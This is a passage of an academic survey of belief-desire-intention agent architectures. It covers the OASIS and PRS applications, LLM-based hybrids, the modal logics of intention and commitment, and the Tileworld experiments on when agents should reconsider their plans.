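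The sequencing agent kept to its chosen landing order until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive at its assigned time. If the wind changed but the aircraft could still keep to the schedule, the agent did not recalculate the order. Rao and Georgeff contrast this with classical decision theory, which would require a new calculation after every change.

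The designers had also made some choices before the system started. An aircraft could reach the airport at a given time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed. The recipes included only the paths that used the least fuel, so the agents never had to compare them with wasteful ones. This is much like putting *borrow* before *buy*, and it partly explains how a simple interpreter could keep up with real traffic.

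Rao and Georgeff's account of OASIS shows that a large BDI system could run on live data. It does not show that the system improved on existing methods, because they do not say whether it reduced delays or saved fuel. They give a more specific result for an air-combat simulator, whose programmers had represented pilots' reasoning as rules in the programming language FORTRAN. After the programmers replaced these rules with plan recipes, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

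Rao and Georgeff attribute such savings partly to the independence of the recipes, which lets a programmer add one for a new situation without editing the others. That seems plausible, but a new recipe can still change what the agent does in old situations. If Anna's programmer put a recipe for downloading e-books above *borrow*, the robot might never visit the library again. The new system also used a higher-level language than FORTRAN as well as BDI concepts, so a fairer test would compare it with another high-level language that had no beliefs, desires or intentions. The figures also come from people who helped develop the approach.

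Rao and Georgeff list further uses of PRS and dMARS in diagnosing faults on the space shuttle, managing telecommunications networks and running business processes. This range is reasonable evidence that the simplified loop was practical.

### Handing parts of the loop to learned components

Writing recipes by hand takes a lot of work, and an agent may be unable to act in a situation its programmer did not foresee. In *Generalised BDI Planning*, Meneguzzi, Fraga Pereira and Oren trace the reliance on such recipes to the limits of planning technology when researchers built the first BDI systems. Recent designs instead use machine learning for some steps, often a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code.

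*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers and sorts them by the part of a BDI agent that uses machine learning. Some papers are listed under more than one part.

| Part of the agent | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sensing | 8 |
| Belief revision | 7 |
| Belief representation | 46 |
| Option generation | 0 |
| Intention filtering | 3 |
| Planning | 62 |

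Of the 62 papers on planning, 51 use machine learning to write new plans. Others use it to choose between existing recipes or to repair a plan after it has failed. Some early systems trained decision trees to predict which recipes would succeed. If the library often closed early on Fridays, a robot with such a tree could learn to choose the bookshop on those days without any change to its recipes.

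Agiollo and Omicini think researchers have avoided option generation and filtering because these steps must be reliable and a neural network's output is hard to verify. A bad plan may fail visibly, but an agent that generates the wrong options may never consider the right one. Their survey counts papers and does not compare how well the systems work. It also includes many LLM agents whose designers do not describe them as BDI systems. An LLM that writes a plan directly from a request may be generating and filtering options without a separate step that a survey could count.

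Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) stay closer to the traditional design. They extended AgentSpeak(L) so that a running agent can use an LLM to generate plans, and they assessed the quality of plans from several models. With an extension like this, Anna's robot could request a new recipe when the library and the bookshop were both closed. The rest of the loop could then run the new recipe like any other.

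Other hybrids use language models mainly for communication. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando's *ChatBDI* (2025) adds an LLM to existing BDI agents so that they can converse, without changing the agents' source code. The BDI program supplies the goals and intentions, and the LLM puts them into ordinary language. In NatBDI, which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes, developers write the recipes in a restricted form of natural language. This should make the recipes easier for others to read and change, while keeping the familiar reasoning cycle.

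The clearest measurements come from LLM agents outside the BDI tradition. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tests a system in which the model first chooses one of four ways of planning, such as following a fixed sequence or searching among alternatives, and a separate program designed for that kind of plan then carries it out. The baseline was Plan+ReAct, in which a model writes a plan and then alternates between reasoning and acting. The new system raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

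These results support one idea behind the BDI interpreter, that an agent may do better if a separate mechanism keeps it to its plan. They don't show that the mechanism needs explicit beliefs and desires. The gain was much smaller on the software problems, and the models did not reliably choose the best way of planning for a task, which limits how much the mechanism can help.

*From Language to Action* (2026) tests LLMs as the planner and controller of a simulated robot. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, succeeded in every trial of both tasks, but it took between 30 and 150 seconds to answer each request. Slowness also led Rao and Georgeff to reject theorem provers as controllers, although newer models may be faster. Some models also treated failed tasks as complete. In a BDI loop, that mistake would make the agent drop its intention too early. A designer could let the LLM write the plan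 but use sensors to check whether it had worked, so that Anna's robot would keep looking until it had the novel.

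## Logics of belief, desire and intention

The designer of a BDI agent must decide how its beliefs, desires and intentions fit together and when it may give up an intention. Since the late 1980s, researchers have written logics that state such decisions precisely enough to prove what follows from them. They disagree about what an intention is. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined it in terms of beliefs and goals, whereas Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman in treating it as a basic state.

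### Possible worlds and branching time

Suppose Anna doesn't know whether the library is open. As far as she knows, there are two ways things could be, which logicians call possible worlds. The worlds she cannot rule out are her belief-accessible worlds, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. If a bus leaves at two in both worlds, she believes that a bus leaves at two. She does not believe that the library is open, because it is closed in one of those worlds.

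Goals and intentions work the same way. Anna has $\varphi$ as a goal if $\varphi$ is true in all her goal-accessible worlds, where things go as she has chosen, and she intends $\varphi$ if it is true in all her intention-accessible worlds. We write $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)$ when she believes $\varphi$, $\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi)$ when she has it as a goal, and $\mathrm{INTEND}(\varphi)$ when she intends it.

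Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single line of events. In the logic that Rao and Georgeff published in 1991, each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. Differences between worlds represent what Anna doesn't know and can't change, such as whether the library is open, while branches within a world represent what she can choose, such as whether to catch the bus. The trees also record whether an action succeeded or failed, because a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails is in a different position from one who never tried.

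In these trees, $\Diamond\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at some point along a path, and $\Box\varphi$ means that it is true at every point. A statement about paths is *optional* if it holds on at least one path from the present, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them. If Anna can either catch the bus to the library or stay at home, it is optional that she will eventually reach the library.

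### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, build intention out of belief, goal and time. Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, sets out the steps. Anna has an achievement goal that $p$ if she has the goal that $p$ will eventually be true and believes that it is false now. The goal is persistent if she will not drop it until she believes either that $p$ is true or that it never will be:

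$$\mathrm{PGOAL}(p) = \mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p) \wedge \mathrm{BEL}(\neg p) \wedge \big[\mathrm{GOAL}(\Diamond p)\ U\ (\mathrm{BEL}(p) \vee \mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p))\big]$$

Here $A\ U\ B$ means that $A$ stays true until $B$ becomes true, or forever if $B$ never does.

An intention is a kind of persistent goal. Anna intends to do something if she has a persistent goal of doing it immediately after believing that she is about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing it by accident. She intends to bring about an outcome if she has a persistent goal of doing something that leads to it, even if she doesn't yet know what that will be. Just before acting, she must believe that she is about to do something that will bring the outcome about. A further condition excludes lucky successes, such as finding the novel on a bench while walking to the bookshop.

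Cohen and Levesque admit that an agent with a persistent goal is fanatical, so they add a version of such goals that depends on a further condition. For example, if Anna is fetching medicine only because her neighbour asked her, she may stop once he withdraws the request.

One objection is that the definition makes Anna's present intention depend on her future. If she intends at noon to go to the library and drops the idea at three for no reason, then by this definition she never had a persistent goal, and so never the intention. Khan observes that nobody can tell whether an agent has a persistent goal until the agent drops it. But people abandon intentions for no good reason, and it seems more accurate to call this a failure to keep an intention than proof that there was none.

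A second objection is that Cohen and Levesque's theory allows a proof that an agent will succeed without assuming that she knows how. The theory assumes that nobody keeps an achievement goal forever. Suppose Anna has a persistent goal of opening a safe, never concludes that this is impossible, and is never wrong when she believes that the safe is open. She must eventually drop the goal, and she can do so only when she believes the safe is open. It follows that the safe will open, whether or not she knows the combination.

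In *Formal Methods in DAI*, Singh, Rao and Georgeff consider this a major weakness, because intending something does not normally include knowing how to do it. They define know-how separately. Anna knows how to open the safe if she knows what to do first and knows that, after each step, she will know what to do next. Being able to dial every combination is not enough, because she also has to know which one to dial.

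### From a decision tree to three sets of worlds

Rao and Georgeff link their logic to decision theory in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (Rao and Georgeff 2013), first published in 1991. They start from a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices, the chance events that affect them and the value of each result. Suppose a pilot must choose between two routes before knowing the weather. The fast route gets her there early (worth 10) if it is calm, but very late (worth 0) if it is windy. The slow route gets her there on time (worth 6) in either case.

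The method removes chance from the tree by making a separate tree for each way the weather could turn out.

| World | Probability | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Wind | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |

The belief-accessible worlds are these two trees with their probabilities, and the desire-accessible worlds are the same trees with their payoffs. The pilot finds the intention-accessible worlds by applying a decision rule. The fast route has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the slow route has an expected value of 6. If the rule is to maximise expected value, both intention-accessible worlds keep the fast route and omit the slow one, so she intends to take the fast route even though she thinks it might be windy.

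A more cautious pilot might use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. The worst result is 0 on the fast route and 6 on the slow one, so her intention-accessible worlds would contain only the slow route. The logic can represent either intention equally well, but it doesn't specify which rule she should use.

Rao and Georgeff's example is a politician who can keep his safe seat in the House of Representatives, run for the Senate or retire. He can also pay for an opinion poll first. Retirement appears in his belief-accessible worlds but not in his goal-accessible ones, because he knows he could retire but isn't considering it. If he uses maximin, he intends to run for the House whatever happens. If he maximises expected value, he intends to hold the poll, then run for the Senate if a majority approves and for the House if not.

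In 1995, Rao and Georgeff suggested that one could also delete paths with zero payoff from the desire-accessible worlds without losing anything. This is not always safe. In the pilot's case, it would delete the fast route from the windy world, although she intends to take that route whatever the weather. Zero is also an arbitrary threshold, since adding 1 to every payoff would not change her choice but would leave no paths to delete.

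After building the worlds, Rao and Georgeff discard the numbers, so the agent either has a given belief, desire or intention or does not. This makes the logic usable when nobody has good estimates of the probabilities, but it omits how close a decision was. For example, the pilot's intention-accessible worlds don't show that she should switch to the slow route if the chance of calm weather falls below 0.6.

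### The axioms and what they do to desire

Rao and Georgeff use the standard axioms K, D, 4 and 5 (together called KD45) for belief, but only K and D for desire and intention. In the table, $X$ stands for belief, desire or intention.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | $X(\varphi \to \psi) \to (X\varphi \to X\psi)$ | If she believes that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, and believes $\varphi$, she believes $\psi$; likewise for desire and intention | All three |
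| D | $X\varphi \to \neg X\neg\varphi$ | She does not believe, desire or intend both $\varphi$ and its opposite | All three |
| 4 | $\mathrm{BEL}\varphi \to \mathrm{BEL}\,\mathrm{BEL}\varphi$ | If she believes something, she believes that she believes it | Belief |
| 5 | $\neg\mathrm{BEL}\varphi \to \mathrm{BEL}\,\neg\mathrm{BEL}\varphi$ | If she does not believe something, she believes that she does not | Belief |

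Another rule, necessitation, makes the agent believe, desire and intend every logical truth. No axiom requires beliefs to be true.

Axiom D is sensible for beliefs and intentions but not for desires, which Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper otherwise allows to be incompatible. Under D, Anna cannot want both to spend the whole day at the pool and to leave it for the library, so the logic cannot describe her until she stops wanting one of them. In Bratman's theory, deliberation serves to resolve such conflicts, but in this logic the desires are already consistent when deliberation begins. Singh, Rao and Georgeff admit that consistent desires are "a great simplification".

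Deleting D alone would make things worse, because with K and necessitation still in place, an agent who desires both $p$ and its negation desires everything. A logic of conflicting desires has to weaken K as well, so that desiring each of two things does not entail desiring both together. As these logics stand, no two desires can conflict, so Hume's claim that only another passion can oppose a passion cannot be stated in them.

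The tree structure allows Anna to want it to be optional that she stays at the pool and also optional that she leaves. This looks like conflict, but it is a single consistent wish to keep her options open, and someone torn between two things usually wants more than to have both options.

### How goals depend on beliefs

An agent should not pursue what it thinks is impossible. There are three well-known ways to build this into the logic.

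- **Realism**, from Cohen and Levesque, requires every goal-accessible world to be belief-accessible. This gives $\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \to \mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi)$.
- **Strong realism** requires every belief-accessible world to contain a goal-accessible one, made by cutting away some of its branches. This gives $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\psi) \to \mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\psi)$.
- **Weak realism** requires only that at least one world be both belief-accessible and goal-accessible. This gives $\mathrm{GOAL}(\varphi) \to \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\neg\varphi)$.

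Realism has the odd result that everything Anna believes is also one of her goals. If she believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, its rising is one of her goals. David Sadek, who revised Cohen and Levesque's theory, thought this was harmless as long as one can distinguish the goals an agent freely chose from those its beliefs imposed. But Khan points out that Sadek's definition doesn't distinguish them.

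Strong realism avoids this result but is too strict in another way. The pilot takes the fast route to arrive early, but in the windy world no path leads to an early arrival, so she doesn't believe that arriving early is an option. Strong realism therefore allows her to intend to take the fast route but not to have the goal that makes it worth taking. Weak realism allows the goal, because she thinks an early arrival is possible. It also allows for people who try to do things that may turn out to be impossible, such as finding a book that the library may not own.

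In 1995, Rao and Georgeff stopped looking for one correct set of constraints. They obtained twelve BDI systems by combining the ways sets of worlds can overlap with the ways one tree can contain another, and left the choice among them to the designer.

### Three commitment strategies

The constraints so far concern a single moment. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper adds one of three axioms to specify how long an intention should last. Let $I$ stand for $\mathrm{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond\varphi)$, the intention that $\varphi$ will come about whatever path events take.

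A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded:

$$I \to \text{inevitable}\,\big(I\ U\ \mathrm{BEL}(\varphi)\big)$$

A single-minded agent may also drop the intention once it no longer believes that success is an option:

$$I \to \text{inevitable}\,\big(I\ U\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\mathrm{BEL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

An open-minded agent may drop it once success is no longer one of its goals:

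$$I \to \text{inevitable}\,\big(I\ U\ (\mathrm{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{optional}\,\Diamond\varphi))\big)$$

Suppose Anna intends to borrow the county's only copy of a novel. If she is single-minded, she can drop this intention when she learns that the copy has been destroyed. If she merely loses interest in the novel, she can drop the intention only if she is open-minded. Under strong realism, an open-minded Anna can also drop it when she learns that the copy has been destroyed, because she no longer has a goal once she stops believing she can achieve it.

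Under strong realism, Anna can intend to borrow the novel only while she believes that borrowing it is an option. If she is blindly committed, she must keep the intention until she believes she has succeeded, so she must also go on believing that she can succeed, whatever she hears about the copy. The 1995 paper accordingly describes a blindly committed agent as one that refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

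An agent can also mix strategies. It might be open-minded about ends but single-minded about means, so that it can change its goals but will not reconsider its chosen means while they remain possible. Which strategy works best depends partly on how quickly the world changes, and researchers have tested this in simulations.

Rao and Georgeff's logic also has a version of the safe problem. They too assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention, so a blindly committed agent must eventually believe that it has succeeded. They concede that this result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They therefore prove another result, for a single-minded agent that does only what it intends to do and keeps its relevant beliefs as it acts. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded. The assumption that it keeps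 those beliefs is reasonable if nothing unexpected happens, but agents need commitment strategies mainly because unexpected things do happen.

### The patient who does not intend the pain

Suppose a patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt. It seems wrong to say that she intends the pain, because if she did, and the filling turned out to be painless, she ought to look for some other way to get hurt. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, she nevertheless has the goal of being in pain.

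1. She has the goal $f$.
2. She believes that $f$ implies $p$.
3. By realism, she has the goal that $f$ implies $p$.
4. By axiom K, she has the goal $p$.

Cohen and Levesque accept this conclusion about goals but deny that the pain has to be a *persistent* goal, so she need not intend it. If she later comes to believe that the filling won't hurt, she can drop the goal of pain without having achieved it or found it impossible. As Rao and Georgeff object, this does not help with a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt. Khan notes that the theory can still avoid concluding that she intends the pain if she believes she is already in pain, since nobody can have an achievement goal for what is already true. But this does not correctly explain why she doesn't intend the pain, because a patient with no toothache doesn't intend it either.

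Rao and Georgeff reject step 3. Strong realism requires every belief-accessible world to contain a goal-accessible one, but it also allows goal-accessible worlds that match nothing the patient believes possible, such as one where she has the filling and feels no pain. The filling then happens in all her goal-accessible worlds and the pain only in some, so only the filling is a goal. The same holds for her intentions. She can still use her belief about the pain in planning, for example by taking a painkiller with her.

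It is odd to describe a painless filling as a world the patient is committed to bringing about when she is certain it cannot happen. The painless world makes more sense as a record of what she would accept. It is also missing when the worlds come from a decision tree. In their paper on deliberation, Rao and Georgeff require the match to run in both directions, so that every goal-accessible world lies inside a belief-accessible one. All the patient's intention-accessible worlds then include the pain, so she intends it after all. They say that relaxing the conditions solves some problems of this kind, but a designer who relaxes them no longer has exactly the worlds that the decision tree supplied.

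Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack reject step 4 instead. As Khan describes their logic, an intention picks out exactly the worlds where its content is true, and the agent need not intend anything else that is true in those worlds. This blocks the inference even when the side effect follows by logic alone.

| Logic | She may later doubt that it hurts | She will always believe that it hurts | The side effect follows by logic alone |
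|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | Blocked | Blocked only if she thinks she is already in pain | Blocked only if she thinks it is already true |
| Rao and Georgeff, strong or weak realism | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Rao and Georgeff, matching in both directions | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Konolige and Pollack | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Konolige and Pollack's solution drops K, so it also loses inferences that people want. An agent that intends to go to the library and intends to buy milk should usually intend to do both, and should notice if it can't. Without K, a designer has to add a separate rule to make it do so.

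### What LORA adds

Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic covers one agent doing one thing at a time. Wooldridge's LORA, the Logic of Rational Agents, labels each belief, desire or intention with the agent who has it, so it can express that Anna believes her sister intends to meet her. It also covers groups. Two people mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. Wooldridge uses such notions to define informing and requesting, and to describe how a team forms and agrees on a plan.

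LORA also has a language for complex actions, which it takes from dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. In this language $a;b$ means doing $a$ and then $b$, and $p?$ is a test that lets the agent continue only if $p$ is true. If we write $+$ for a choice between two actions, the plan "borrow the novel if the library is open, otherwise buy it" becomes

$$(\textit{open}?;\ \textit{borrow}) + (\neg\textit{open}?;\ \textit{buy})$$

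This brings the logic closer to the plan recipes that programs use. However, LORA keeps the KD45 axioms for belief and the K and D axioms for desire and intention, so its agents still cannot have conflicting desires.

### Perfect reasoners and real programs

Because of K and necessitation, an agent in these logics believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Logicians call this logical omniscience, and it helped make the 1995 interpreter impractical. For example, if Anna knows the rules of chess, she must also know whether White can always force a win, which nobody has worked out. The same problem affects desire and intention, so Anna must also intend that one plus one equal two.

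Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem and say that a weaker semantics without K or necessitation would partly solve it. Singh, Rao and Georgeff suggest another reply when they distinguish an agent reasoning in a logic from a designer using the logic to reason about the agent. If only the designer uses the logic, "the agent believes $\varphi$" can mean that $\varphi$ follows from the information the agent has stored, whether or not the agent could ever work it out. This reply works well for a thermostat or a small controller, but less well when the agent's behaviour depends on which consequences it has noticed, as a chess player's does.

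Many system builders also doubted that such logics were very relevant to practical programs. Rao and Georgeff replied that a designer could still use them to specify an agent and check its behaviour in advance, for example by model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for violations of a stated property.

But such a check applies to the running program only if the program satisfies the axioms. The book-fetching robot written in Jason does not, since it can pursue incompatible goals at once and drop a goal after bringing home the wrong book. Khan attributes most of this gap between the logics and the programs to how agent languages represent goals. The logics represent goals as states of the world to bring about, whereas most of the languages represent them as procedures to carry out. By 2007, several languages had added goals that represent states of the world, but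 many of them still did not require an agent's plans to be consistent with those goals.

### Intention without a stored commitment

A neural network may have no separate record of its intentions for a logic to describe. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention without requiring such a record. Its definition builds on work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner and uses a causal model, which specifies how variables, including the agent's choice and utility, depend on one another. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some alternative choice would have been at least as good had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

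Suppose the dental patient values the filling at 10 and the pain at −3. Going to the dentist is then worth 7 and staying at home is worth 0. If she would get the filling even at home, staying would be worth 10 and she would have no reason to go. If she would feel the pain even at home, staying would be worth −3 and she would still go. She therefore intends the filling and not the pain. Guaranteeing both at home would make staying worth 7, the same as going, but under the definition she intends only the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee removes her reason to go.

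The definition also works for the pilot's case, which was a problem for strong realism. If she were sure to arrive early in calm weather whichever route she took, the slow route would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, which is more than the 7 she expects from the fast one. So she intends to arrive early if it is calm.

Ward and colleagues use the definition to infer intentions from behaviour in language models and in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The definition is therefore useful for systems whose designers did not build in beliefs or desires. But the inference depends on having the right causal model. If the model omits something the agent cares about, the test may identify the wrong outcome as the reason for the agent's choice.

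The definition captures the aim with which an agent acts, while Bratman's theory is mainly about commitment. An agent that recalculated its best option every second and never committed to anything could still count as intending the results. The definition also derives intention from a causal model and a utility function, which play the parts of belief and desire, so a Humean who thinks intentions are nothing more than beliefs and desires could accept it unchanged. Bratman could accept it as an account of acting with an aim, but not of commitment.

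## When an agent should reconsider its intentions

Bratman and colleagues conclude that plans should resist reconsideration without being irrevocable, because agents form them with limited time and limited knowledge. An agent that recalculated its best option every second would lose the time that intentions are meant to save, and the world might change again before it finished calculating. An agent that never recalculated would keep following outdated plans. If Anna decided to borrow a novel and refused to think about it again, she would keep trying the library door after the building had closed for good.

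Commitment strategies such as single-mindedness specify when an agent may drop an intention. A designer also has to decide when the agent should spend time checking whether to drop it. Cariani separates this decision from the question of how to repair the rest of a plan after a change of mind. If Anna hears about a concert, she may or may not reconsider how to spend her afternoon. She has to rearrange the meeting with her sister only if she reconsiders and chooses the concert.

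### The filter override and the repair robot

The filter in the 1988 design discards options that conflict with the agent's adopted plans, unless they meet a condition listed in the filter override. The agent weighs an option that meets one against what it already intended, and may still keep its intention. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it does not.

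They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do, starting with a terminal whose display has failed. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie plans to replace the tube and brings a new one. The table gives six versions of what happens next.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | What deliberation shows, or would have shown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
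| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turning it up is much cheaper than fitting a new tube | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the time spent deciding | Caution does not pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replacement is still best | Caution does not pay |
| There is a spare tube of another type, which is worse than Rosie's | No | Rosie would have kept to its plan | Boldness pays |
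| The spare is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Rosie would have switched at little cost | Boldness does not pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would disrupt important jobs | No | Rosie would have switched, but at too high a cost | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie fits the worse tube, although it would have chosen the better one if it had deliberated. Bratman and colleagues do not consider this a design flaw, because deliberating and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

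The designer cannot judge each case in advance and has to choose a general level of sensitivity. A more sensitive Rosie will miss fewer improvements but waste more time reconsidering. If tubes are expensive, it may be a good policy to reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though Rosie will sometimes waste time on an old tube that is not worth repairing. If one tube is much like another, it may be better to ignore spares, even though she will sometimes miss an easy improvement.

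Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. However, fruitless deliberation is easier to detect than a missed opportunity. Rosie can detect when it has deliberated and kept its plan, but it never compares that plan with the spare tubes it ignores. An agent that learned only from the mistakes it detected might become too bold.

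### Why no override can always be right

Suppose Rosie had a perfect override, which started deliberation about a conflicting option only when deliberating would lead to a worthwhile change. Rosie would know as soon as deliberation began that it was going to switch, so it could skip the deliberation and switch immediately.

The override also has to take much less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate about everything. If such an override were also perfect, the designer could remove deliberation altogether. So if a task requires deliberation, any such override for it will sometimes be wrong.

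This argument works best when there is only one rival to the current plan. If the library burns down, Anna can tell that she should reconsider, but she still has to decide whether to buy the novel, order it by post or go swimming instead. A check on whether a plan is still *possible* can therefore be very reliable without making deliberation unnecessary. It is harder to know when to reconsider a plan that would still work, because something else might be better.

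### The Tileworld experiments

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulation for testing agents in a changing environment. The agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to earn points. Holes appear while it is moving, so it may have to choose between the hole it is heading for and a new one.

Pollack and Ringuette built their agent on the 1988 design and tried two ways for it to deliberate. It could simply choose the hole with the highest score, or it could estimate the value of each hole $h$ as

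$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

Here $\text{dist}(a,h)$ is the agent's distance from the hole, and $\text{dist}(h,t_i)$ is the hole's distance from each of the $n$ tiles needed to fill it. The tile distances count twice, as if the agent had to walk from the hole to each tile and back. Suppose a 60-point hole is 4 steps away and needs two tiles, which are 2 and 3 steps from it. Its value is 60/(4 + 4 + 6), or about 4.3. A 30-point hole that is 2 steps away and needs two tiles, each 1 step from it, has a value of 30/(2 + 2 + 2) = 5. An agent using this estimate would choose the 30-point hole.

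The override, however, compares only scores. It makes the agent reconsider if the new hole is worth over $v$ points more than the current one, where the experimenter chooses $v$. If $v$ is 20 and the agent is heading for the 60-point hole, it will never consider the 30-point hole, though it would choose that hole if it did. A negative $v$ makes the agent consider some lower-scoring holes too. If $v$ is −40, the agent will consider the 30-point hole, but it will also spend time on many holes that are not worth considering.

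Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a timer. Their cautious agent reconsidered at every tick, their intermediate agent after a fixed number of ticks, and their bold agent only after completing its current plan. They compared these agents at different rates of change and with different planning times. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they didn't waste time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents "stubborn", since changing one's plans can also be bold.

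In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack returned to these experiments with a richer Tileworld. The original had given agents too little to deliberate about, because their only goal was to fill holes and how they filled a hole didn't affect its value. In the new version, holes and tiles had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but this used more fuel, so it had to visit a filling station. It could also earn points by stockpiling tiles.

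Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The most committed agent scored better on average at every rate of change, though the difference was "not enormous". The difference was statistically significant except in the slowest and fastest worlds. In the slowest world, scores varied a great deal between trials, and in the fastest, both agents failed at almost everything.

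Commitment helped most at intermediate rates of change. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. As a world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so it gains more by ignoring most of them. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good opportunity matters more. Beyond a certain point, more committed agents no longer scored higher than less committed ones.

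Pollack describes her results as replicating those of Kinny and Georgeff, and both studies show that commitment can help. But her committed agents never did worse than the others on average, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did worse than cautious ones in worlds that changed quickly. This may be because Pollack's filter let an agent make an exception for an important option, which a timer cannot do. The time agents spent planning may also have mattered.

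### An agent that chooses its own policy

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) varied how long planning takes and added an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. The agent's decision rule adapts a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent can take. The value of deliberating is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus what the agent loses by taking the time to deliberate. The agent deliberates when this value is positive and otherwise takes the next step of its plan.

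Calculating this value exactly would itself take too long, so Schut and Wooldridge used a simple rule. The agent keeps going if

$$\text{distance to intended hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to all squares}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}}$$

Otherwise, it deliberates. Suppose the intended hole is 6 steps away and the average distance to a square is 10. If the agent estimates that one new hole has appeared since it last deliberated, the right-hand side is 10 and it continues. If it estimates two, the right-hand side is 5 and it deliberates. The agent knows how often holes tend to appear, but not where or when the new ones did.

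Schut and Wooldridge ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps on a 20 × 20 grid. Planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps, and the rate of change ranged from 1 to 80. When planning took no steps, the bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, after which the cautious agent did better. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate. When planning took 4 steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it planned again before every move. The adaptive agent then scored about as well as the bold one but made far fewer moves, which is an advantage only if there is a reason to limit movement.

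These results suggest that the best policy depends on how long planning takes as well as how fast the world changes. The same probably applies to agents that plan with large language models, which can be slow to answer. A robot that consulted one before every step would resemble the cautious agent with slow planning, and would need a faster way to notice that its plan had gone wrong.

Schut and Wooldridge found, surprisingly, that the adaptive agent reconsidered more often as planning took longer. They explain that more can change while an agent is making a slow plan, so it should check the plan sooner. But although their general model has a term for planning time, the rule they used in Tileworld does not, so nothing in the rule would make the agent reconsider less often when planning was slow. They also told the agent how quickly holes appear, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building would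 have to learn how quickly its surroundings change.

### Cariani's cheap comparisons

Cariani looks for a policy that would work for planning agents in general. Comparing scores fails even in slightly modified versions of Tileworld. Suppose an agent has 95 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a distant 60-point hole when a 5-point hole opens beside it. Filling the new hole would let it finish almost immediately, but the hole's score is too low to trigger the override. A timer is no better, because whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not just on how much time has passed.

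A more general override would compare the two options' overall desirability. This would handle the 5-point hole, but deliberation makes the same comparison, so the override would take nearly as much computation as the deliberation it is meant to limit.

Cariani also objects that the adaptive rule takes no account of how much the holes are worth or how close the new ones are. The rule also makes an agent near the edge of the grid more likely to keep its plan, simply because the average distance to other squares is greater there. Cariani doubts that it helps to call such a rule metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, when the agent only compares two features of its environment. Any decision to reconsider is metareasoning in a loose sense, but it need not resemble deliberation.

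Bratman suggested that people usually reconsider, or fail to, without reflecting on whether they should. According to Bratman, this is rational if it comes from general habits that are reasonable to have, judged by their consequences. Cariani's proposal for artificial agents is similarly unreflective. The agent should reconsider if a rival option is much better on at least one feature that costs almost nothing to check:

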